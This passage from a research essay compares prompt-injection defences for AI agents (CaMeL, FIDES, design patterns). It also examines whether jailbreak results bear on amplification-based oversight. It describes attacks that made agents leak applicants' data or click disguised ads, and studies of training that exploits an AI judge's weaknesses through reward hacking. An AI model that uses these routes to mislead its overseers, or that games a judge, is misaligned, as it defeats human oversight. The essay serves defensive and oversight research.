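Willison's 2023 post doesn't mention Christiano. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) traces CaMeL to Willison's pattern and to computer security research from the 1970s and 1980s. The papers by Peters-Gill and colleagues and Choi and colleagues cite Willison but not Christiano. The two lines of work therefore seem to have developed the same technique independently, and they use it differently.

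| | Meta-execution | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| What the deciding agent reads | A fixed opening question, then any messages it chooses to open | The user's whole request, but no untrusted text |
| Who can open a hidden text | Any agent with a pointer to it | Only the quarantined model |
| How much one reader sees | A small piece | Up to a whole email or document |
| What the reference records | Only where to find the message | Also the source of the data and its permitted readers |
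| What limits the damage from a misled reader | Other agents' checks | The reader's lack of tools, and rules in ordinary code |

Christiano's meta-execution relies on agents choosing not to open too much, whereas CaMeL's interpreter prevents the planner from opening anything. CaMeL can therefore offer a guarantee, while meta-execution has only an argument that it is secure. But CaMeL protects less, because it leaves its planner exposed to jailbreaks and does not prevent an attacker from controlling its reader. Meta-execution puts even the user's words behind a pointer and is meant to keep every reader safe.

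### The cost in completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace chat systems. Some of the data in these systems contains injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks with "comparable task performance". In later tests, the drop in task performance varied widely and was often large. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

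| Study | Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* (2026) | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% |
| Choi and colleagues, strictest settings | GPT-5.2 | 86.5% | 36.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5, leaving out tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% |

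Peters-Gill and colleagues split each task among several agents and set no rules for CaMeL to enforce, so their figures reflect the drawbacks of planning in advance but not those of blocking actions. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's released code and found that it completed 29 of the 97 tasks and stopped all 629 attacks.

Some of the low figures may partly reflect how researchers set up the tests. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include one, and both CaMeL's developers and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add one. *AgentSys* and *SecureClaw* tested CaMeL as a rival to their own defences, and may have put less work into helping it succeed.

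Stronger models generally lose less. But on a second benchmark, which covers industrial equipment maintenance, task completion fell from 88.4 to 67.0 percent for Claude Fable 5 and from 87.5 to 82.1 percent for GPT-5.5. In many of the failures, the agent needed an extra step that became apparent only after a tool returned its results. An ordinary agent can add the step at that point, but CaMeL's planner has to anticipate it.

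Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a precise account of which tasks suffer. Let S(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data is d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works whatever the data contains:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d.

Forwarding the latest three emails to a colleague meets this condition, because the actions can refer to the emails by name. Carrying out whatever is due today on a to-do list doesn't, because the list determines the actions. A planner that can't read the list can prepare only for the kinds of item it expects. Wei Dai predicted a similar loss for overseers with narrow inputs, although they would read the data in fragments, whereas this planner works without seeing it.

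Recent models already resist AgentDojo's standard attacks. None of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. The benchmark therefore shows little of what developers gain by accepting CaMeL's drawbacks, which is protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### Letting a few bits through

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a more flexible system. Its planner chooses actions as it goes, and FIDES hides a tool's output from the planner only when that output is less trusted than what the planner has already seen. If the next action depends on hidden text, the planner can ask a quarantined model a restricted question about it.

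Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any of the latest three emails requests a meeting. The planner's first query checks for such a request and can return only yes or no. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the details into a variable, and the planner creates the event without reading them. A malicious email can cause a false yes and supply false details, but it can't instruct the planner to do anything else.

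A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. FIDES records each answer's type and source, and its rules can permit a one-bit answer where they would forbid free text. This is close to Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer. A series of answers can carry more information, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases, but the planner decides what each answer means.

In tests with AgentDojo's injections, 152 attacks did real harm with a basic planner, 21 with FIDES when it enforced no rules, and none when it did. Hiding text and checking actions therefore both contributed to its security. With the rules enforced, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used OpenAI's o1.

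### Screens and teams of agents

Google and Microsoft have published the code for CaMeL and FIDES. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts both systems to agents that operate a computer through its screen. This is hard because such agents normally look at the screen before every click, whereas here the planner has to write out in advance what to do if, say, a cookie notice appears or the browser is already open. A typical plan contained 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

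With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the protected agent kept 57 percent of the unprotected agent's performance with five attempts at each task, and 28 percent with one. Attackers could also exploit the branches in the agent's plan. An advertisement made to look like a cookie notice caused the reading model to report a notice to dismiss, and the agent clicked on the advertisement. The plan allowed that click, so the attack did not violate control-flow integrity. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They had a second model check the first one's reports, but some attacks still succeeded.

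Protection can also fail when several CaMeL agents work together. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague. One agent read the database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. An instruction planted in the database therefore reached the messaging agent's planner, which emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

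Each agent had control-flow integrity, but the group didn't. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any system with more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data has this weakness, because some user request will let that data shape a plan. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point that a system can lack a safety property that its parts have.

The remedy brings CaMeL closer to meta-execution. An agent's request now consists of an instruction and a separate set of named variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction whose wording depends on a tool's output, so the receiving planner reads something like "send the provided content to the recipient" and can't see the value of either variable. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when it protected each agent separately, and never with the new format. For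 GPT-5.5, the change lowered the share of tasks completed from 73.2 to 66.0 percent.

Writing the plan first has another advantage, because software can check it before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate a CaMeL plan into a diagram of every state it can pass through, then test it against rules about the whole sequence. For a security team's agent, one rule might be

Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host)),

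meaning that the agent never cuts a computer off from the network without approval. If some path through the plan breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the planner can use it to repair the plan. CaMeL alone would discover the problem only when it reached the forbidden action.

### Six ways to limit an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, place these designs in a wider family. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while such agents depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower purposes and making it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. The table describes their six patterns.

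| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it picks, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any outside data | The content of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | The answer about the attacker's own document |
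| Dual LLM | Willison's two models and controller | The values of the variables |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's words after turning them into, for example, a database query | The query |

These patterns are attractive for an email assistant or a booking agent because the third column is short. Most of the harm such agents can do comes from actions the user never wanted, which these patterns greatly restrict.

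### When the text itself has to be judged

The quarantined model is still as easy to mislead as any other. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make it return an empty summary, which the planner would pass on without detecting the error.

Choi and colleagues measured this weakness with 108 attacks that planted false data instead of instructions. Some made a message appear to come from someone the user trusted. The agent carried on with the user's task but relied on the false data. These attacks succeeded 49.1 percent of the time against an undefended agent using GPT-5.2, though ordinary injections almost never worked on it. Separating the two models, without rules on data, reduced the rate only to 25 percent.

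CaMeL's strictest settings stopped all of these attacks. Under those settings, if an untrusted value decides which branch of the plan runs, the branch's output also counts as untrusted. The rules then block any sensitive use of that output, which is largely why the agent completed so few of its ordinary tasks.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that screens job applications. If a separate model scores each résumé, hidden instructions in one résumé can't lower another applicant's score, but they can still raise that résumé's own score. The researchers are not very worried by this, since an applicant could get the same result by sending a résumé that looks particularly good.

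An overseer can't dismiss the problem so easily, because its whole job is to tell good arguments from ones that only look good. Suppose it must decide whether to approve a proposal that another AI system supports with a long argument. A planner could write a program that asks a quarantined model whether the argument is sound and approves the proposal if the answer is yes. A misleading argument then only has to change the answer from no to yes. The overseer would approve a bad proposal even though every action is in the plan and control-flow integrity holds.

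Stricter labels don't help here, because the overseer needs to know whether a claim is true and labels only show where it came from. The argument comes from the system under review, so it and any verdict based on it count as untrusted. A rule against acting on untrusted verdicts would block every approval, and a rule that allowed acting on them would give no protection against a convincing but unsound argument.

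The separation would still limit the damage, because a bad argument couldn't change the criteria, affect the overseer's judgement of other proposals, or use the overseer's tools to contact anyone. Meta-execution is meant to protect the judgement of the argument itself as well. Developers could combine the two by using a meta-execution group as CaMeL's quarantined reader, if such a group can judge an argument in pieces.

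## Whether jailbreak evidence bears on amplification-based oversight

Most of the attacks described so far made an assistant answer a forbidden request or obey a stranger's instructions. The models in Christiano's scheme instead judge and train other systems. Jailbreaks are much stronger evidence that such overseers need protection than that security amplification would fail to protect them.

### Overseers as targets

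Language models would now do much of the overseeing in Christiano's scheme. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind expects that it will be impractical for people to check every action of a very powerful model, even with AI assistance. It would give most of the checking to models that are cheaper to run, called judges, which score outputs during training or watch for dangerous actions after it. A judge will typically be weaker than the model it checks.

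Training a system on an overseer's approval pushes it towards outputs that the overseer mistakenly scores highly. Suppose one output in a million is worthless, but the overseer scores it above any good output. Someone who samples a few outputs at random will almost never see it. But if a search generates ten million outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, it has a 99.995 percent chance of choosing a worthless one.

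In 2016, Christiano gave this danger as a reason for security amplification. He wanted overseers whose ratings could safely guide a very large search. He also warned that the method couldn't directly protect an overseer from the agent it was training, because distillation already requires an overseer that understands what the agent is doing. But when he later discussed how reinforcement learning might exploit the overseer, he said he mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification. Perhaps he meant that a secure overseer from one round would supervise training in the next, in which case the first round would need some other protection.

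### FAR.AI's argument about helpers

In 2023, FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* divides an alignment scheme into a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which train or check it. If the main system exploits a weak helper, the helper may approve it even though it isn't aligned. FAR.AI worried less about outsiders attacking the main system, since an aligned system that they can trick isn't necessarily dangerous.

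The table gives its ratings. Scalable oversight here means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone.

| Approach | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learnt reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
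| Imitation-based amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high when the helper supplies the training signal, because exploiting the helper then improves the main system's score.

FAR.AI rates the model's incentive to exploit weaknesses in its copies as low under imitation-based amplification, because training rewards the new model for matching the group's answers, not for getting a high score. A model that asks its own copies questions also has a reason to avoid ones that would make them fail. But FAR.AI rates the model's ability to exploit such weaknesses as high, because it may know its own weaknesses well. One bad answer could also spread through the rest of the group's work, a risk that FAR.AI connects to security amplification.

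This relatively favourable rating applies only to imitation. In Christiano's fuller version, the amplified overseer also rewards the new model, which creates the same high incentive as other forms of scalable oversight. He didn't think imitation would remove the problem, because a competitive system has to search many possible actions for the one it rates highest, and this search can find flaws in its own ratings. Another participant in the discussion replied that the group's search should be safer than a training algorithm's, because the group understands the situation and can limit which actions it considers. That would reduce the risk, but the group would need some idea of where its judgement is weak.

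FAR.AI estimated a 20 percent chance that adversarial fragility will be solved before transformative AI, a 45 percent chance that it will be solved afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that it will never be solved. It was more interested in methods that remain safe even when their parts are vulnerable. Security amplification would be such a method if it worked, since it is meant to build a secure group from insecure members. FAR.AI's argument is therefore a reason to want security amplification, but it doesn't show whether the method can succeed.

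### One model that reads everything

Most jailbreak experiments target a single model that reads everything the attacker writes. Christiano's meta-execution is supposed to prevent any one model from doing so, which means a successful jailbreak shows what can happen without that protection.

The objection is sound as a defence of meta-execution, but developers are mostly pursuing other methods. Google DeepMind planned to concentrate on debate, in which two copies of a model point out to a judge the flaws in each other's answers. The judge follows only one of many possible lines of argument, but still reads text that the debaters wrote to win, and nothing restricts that text to inputs that someone has tested.

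In some debate experiments, the judge answers questions about a story after reading only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the text. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, two early studies with human debaters found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. A later study found that debate helped when strong human debaters took part but not when GPT-4 replaced them. These experiments are more relevant than a jailbreak because they include a dishonest debater with a reason to mislead the judge. But they measure how often the judge is right rather than how much work it takes to find an argument that fools the judge.

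Jailbreak evidence therefore applies fairly directly to a model judging a debate, and much less directly to a group in which no member sees the whole argument.

### People and training algorithms as attackers

A training algorithm may never find a weakness that a red team finds in minutes, because it only reinforces behaviour that the model has already produced and the overseer has rewarded. A person attacking the model can choose a goal, study each failure and try something new.

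Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, tested how training finds a judge's weaknesses. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, using a language model judge as the only source of reward. A reliable answer checker recorded the true results but had no influence on training. Beforehand, the researchers measured how often the model produced each of 14 types of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted them. If the model produces a type with probability p, the judge accepts it with probability f, and each training step uses N answers, the expected number of rewards per step is

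E = N × p × f.

Lyu and colleagues called this the exposure, and N was 256. Before any special preparation, the model produced these answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03. The unprepared model exploited nothing in 300 steps of training.

The researchers then taught the model to produce the worthless answers at chosen rates. In 12 of the 33 main runs that started this way, the model learned to exploit the judge. The first type exploited always had the highest exposure, but it was the type the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs. No type with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited. A list of inputs that fool an overseer can therefore exaggerate the danger from training, because the model may almost never produce them.

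Other results from the experiment are less reassuring. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one type of worthless answer, and training exploited another type each time. Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't protect a judge from exploitation either. Of two related judges compared on hard problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

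Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer is reinforced in proportion to

√((1 − q) / q).

When a judge accepts only one answer, that answer gets about 4.6 times as much reinforcement as each answer gets when six are accepted. On hard problems, the only answer the judge accepts is often worthless. Amplification is meant for hard problems, so its overseers would often work under these conditions.

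This affects how reliable an overseer needs to be. Discussing judges that might collude with the model they check, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests that flagging bad behaviour half of the time is probably enough to train it away. But that depends on how much reward good behaviour earns. In six further runs by Lyu and colleagues, the model learned to exploit some worthless answers even though the judge rejected them on 30 to 40 percent of problems. The original model solved the hard problems only about 17 percent of the time, so these answers still earned more reward than honest attempts.

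With longer training, a model could also find rarer weaknesses. In the main runs, exploitation began after the judge had rewarded a type of answer between 234 and 804 times. If a similar number were needed at an exposure of 0.03, exploitation would take thousands of steps to begin instead of a few hundred. The run that led Zhao and colleagues to study empty answers collapsed without anyone teaching the model to produce them. A capable model may not have to rely on chance, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 when they deliberately tried to learn how a benchmark scored them.

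People can correct the overseer while training continues, so it only has to be right about outputs the current model produces, and its mistakes may require extra human labels instead of causing lasting harm. FAR.AI accepts that such corrections help, but warns that the main system may exploit the overseer faster than people can respond, or learn to fool people too. The danger of fooling people is greatest on tasks they can't judge unaided, which are the ones amplification is for.

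### Refusal and judgement

*Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. Cooperation includes being honest and following instructions. By this definition, many jailbreaks aren't attacks, because a model that gives a user dangerous information may still be honest and follow the user's instructions. It has broken its developer's rules, but it wouldn't necessarily mislead the developer when judging another model.

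Prompt injection fits the definition much better, since the model follows someone else's instructions instead of serving its user. A judge that approves a worthless answer is harder to classify. It may be trying to help and make a mistake, which Christiano would call incompetence, but training rewards the worthless answer either way.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys attacks on language models used as judges. In one study it covers, three methods for detecting text designed to manipulate a judge missed between 40 and 100 percent of the attacks. Such studies provide direct evidence of oversight failures, so there is no need to infer them from jailbreaks.

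Some weaknesses may affect both refusal and judgement. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, sampling ten answers to each. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented harmless text in similar ways. They concluded that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, as well as gaps in safety training. A model acting as a judge relies on such representations too, but the experiment measured only harmful answers, so it doesn't show that an input that defeats a model's refusals also corrupts its judgement.

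*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies oversight more directly, using four games in which a weaker model tries to oversee a stronger opponent. The games include debate and finding hidden flaws in code. Oversight improved with the overseer's general ability. The paper also models a chain in which each system oversees a stronger one. In its numerical examples, the chain succeeded less than 52 percent of the time when the final system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. These results are better evidence than jailbreaks about whether a weak model can oversee a strong one, though they don't test meta-execution either.

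### The untested design

No published experiment appears to have run the low-bandwidth scheme on language models, with each member of a group restricted to a fixed set of small inputs while an attacker tries to mislead the group. Each of the closest studies leaves out an essential part of this test. CaMeL hides untrusted text from its planner but lets another model read whole documents. The system that solved the Towers of Hanoi split a very long task into small steps, but nobody tested it against an attacker. Ought's trials divided the task of judging arguments into parts, but used people instead of language models.

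No one has shown in a test that a low-bandwidth group of models resists attack, which weakens the arguments both for and against this form of protection. Existing jailbreaks can't refute it because they targeted models that didn't have it. The results on single models still matter because the group would consist of such models, which can misread even individual tokens.

### Weaknesses from people and from learning

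Whether jailbreak evidence bears on amplification-based oversight depends largely on where the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit come from, because Christiano expected his method to remove only those that "came from the human" and not those introduced by learning.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the same input would fool a careful person in the model's position. The table applies this test to several weaknesses discussed so far. The classification is rough because nobody has traced most jailbreaks to their causes.

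| Weakness | Would it fool a careful person? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive but unsound argument | Sometimes | Human judgement |
| A false claim of authorisation | Sometimes | Human habits of trust, or poor training |
| A genuine quotation that misleads without its context | Often | The limited view given to the judge |
| A harmful request in an unusual format | Rarely | Gaps in safety training |
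| An empty answer marked as correct | Almost never | Learning |
| A glitch token | No | Learning |

Many jailbreaks probably have several causes. Role-play may work partly because the model learnt from human writing how people stay in character. But a person who understood that a request was dangerous wouldn't normally forget this because someone had encoded it. Attacks found by automatic searches for strings of tokens look even less human.

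Researchers in image recognition had a similar argument about the source of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) claimed that these examples exploit real patterns in the data that people don't use. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presented some that came from quirks of the trained classifier instead. Both causes may operate in language models. Neither is a weakness in the overseer's judgement, so security amplification wouldn't necessarily remove either one for good.

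### If distillation restores the weaknesses

Security amplification could still help with learned weaknesses before distillation. If one model fails on a strange string of tokens, a group of models in which no member sees the whole string may handle it safely. But when developers distill the group by training a single model to imitate it, the new model may acquire weaknesses that the group didn't have.

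Let H be the difficulty, in bits, of the simplest attack that comes from human judgement, and suppose that each round adds d bits. Let L be the difficulty of the simplest attack that distillation introduces, and suppose it is the same every round. After n rounds, the difficulty of attacking the distilled model is

Dₙ = min(H + nd, L).

With H = 20, d = 3 and L = 30, the difficulty reaches 29 bits after three rounds and 30 after the fourth. It then stays at 30, so further rounds don't make the model more secure, even though they may make it more capable.

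Developers could keep some of the gain by using the group itself, rather than its distilled copy, as the overseer. If splitting works equally well against learned weaknesses, one round of amplification raises the difficulty from 30 to 33 bits. Three rounds without distillation raise it to 39, but they also bring back the growth in computation that distillation was supposed to avoid. If each agent makes ten calls, every question needs about 1,000 calls at the lowest level.

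A distillation experiment shows that training a model on a safer model's answers doesn't necessarily make it as secure. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three open models on OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. For testing, they used a separate set of prompts, on which o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers 3.1 percent of the time.

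| Model trained on o1-mini's answers | Jailbreak success before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen were consistent across repeated training runs, but Llama's was too small to be reliable. Zhang and colleagues partly blame o1-mini's more nuanced answers, which discussed sensitive subjects without giving harmful help. Removing these answers from the training data reduced the damage and made two models safer than they were originally. The result is therefore a warning about one way of distilling, not evidence that distillation always restores weaknesses. The students were also existing chat models with their own safety training, and the teacher was a single model instead of an amplified group.

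Imitation can also make two models share weaknesses. Angell and colleagues found that training a source model on a target's harmless answers made jailbreaks developed on the source work better against the target, even though the training included none of the target's answers to harmful requests. In Christiano's loop, each new model imitates a group built from copies of the old one, so it might inherit weaknesses that never appear in the training data.

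Checking every small input would help only with the first overseers. Christiano expected agents in later rounds to read whole sentences and longer messages directly, and developers can't test all of those.

Adversarial training in every round might raise L, as Christiano intended. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls robust generalisation especially important for judges used in training, but says it isn't clear that adversarial training will eventually produce a robust model rather than keep fixing one easily found weakness after another. It also proposes using each aligned generation of models to judge the next, which raises the same question of whether security carries over between generations.

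### An experiment on repeated rounds

Researchers could test much of this by combining the method of Lyu and colleagues with a small version of Christiano's loop. They would build three overseers from the same language model and give each about the same amount of computation:

- one model that reads the whole of each submission and reasons for longer
- several copies that each read the whole submission and then vote
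- a low-bandwidth group whose members read only small inputs from a set that the researchers have already tested

The overseers would judge long mathematical arguments or computer programs, some with hidden errors. A reliable checker, not used in training, would provide the correct verdicts. The tasks should be hard enough that a model in training usually fails, since exploitation appeared under those conditions.

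1. The researchers measure how well each overseer judges ordinary submissions. An overseer that rejects everything is hard to fool but useless, so they compare security only at similar levels of accuracy.
2. Human and automated attackers get equal time and computation to find bad submissions that each overseer approves. Some attackers take part only in the final test, to check that improvements aren't limited to familiar attacks.
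3. A new model trains against each overseer. The researchers record when its approval rate rises while its true success rate falls.
4. They distil each overseer into a single model, attack that model in the same way, and build the next overseer from copies of it. They repeat the whole process for at least three rounds.

If each round doubled the effort needed for an attack and distillation preserved the gain, attacking the low-bandwidth system would take eight times as much effort after three rounds. If distillation restored the weaknesses, each group would be harder to attack than its members, but the distilled models would remain about as vulnerable as the original. If splitting the task gave no protection, the group would be about as easy to fool as one model.

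The researchers could also investigate why the successful attacks worked. They could show the attacks to careful people, and any that fooled them too would probably exploit a human weakness. They could also repeat the distillation from different starting points and try the attacks on the resulting models. If an attack worked on only one of them, that would suggest an accident of training.

The experiment would be expensive but feasible with small models. A run like those of Lyu and colleagues uses 76,800 judgements, so a group that needed 100 calls for each would make about 7.7 million short calls. A good result wouldn't guarantee that the method would work for much more capable systems. The low-bandwidth group might also be unable to judge the submissions at all. Christiano considered the largest open question about meta-execution to be whether it could work at all.
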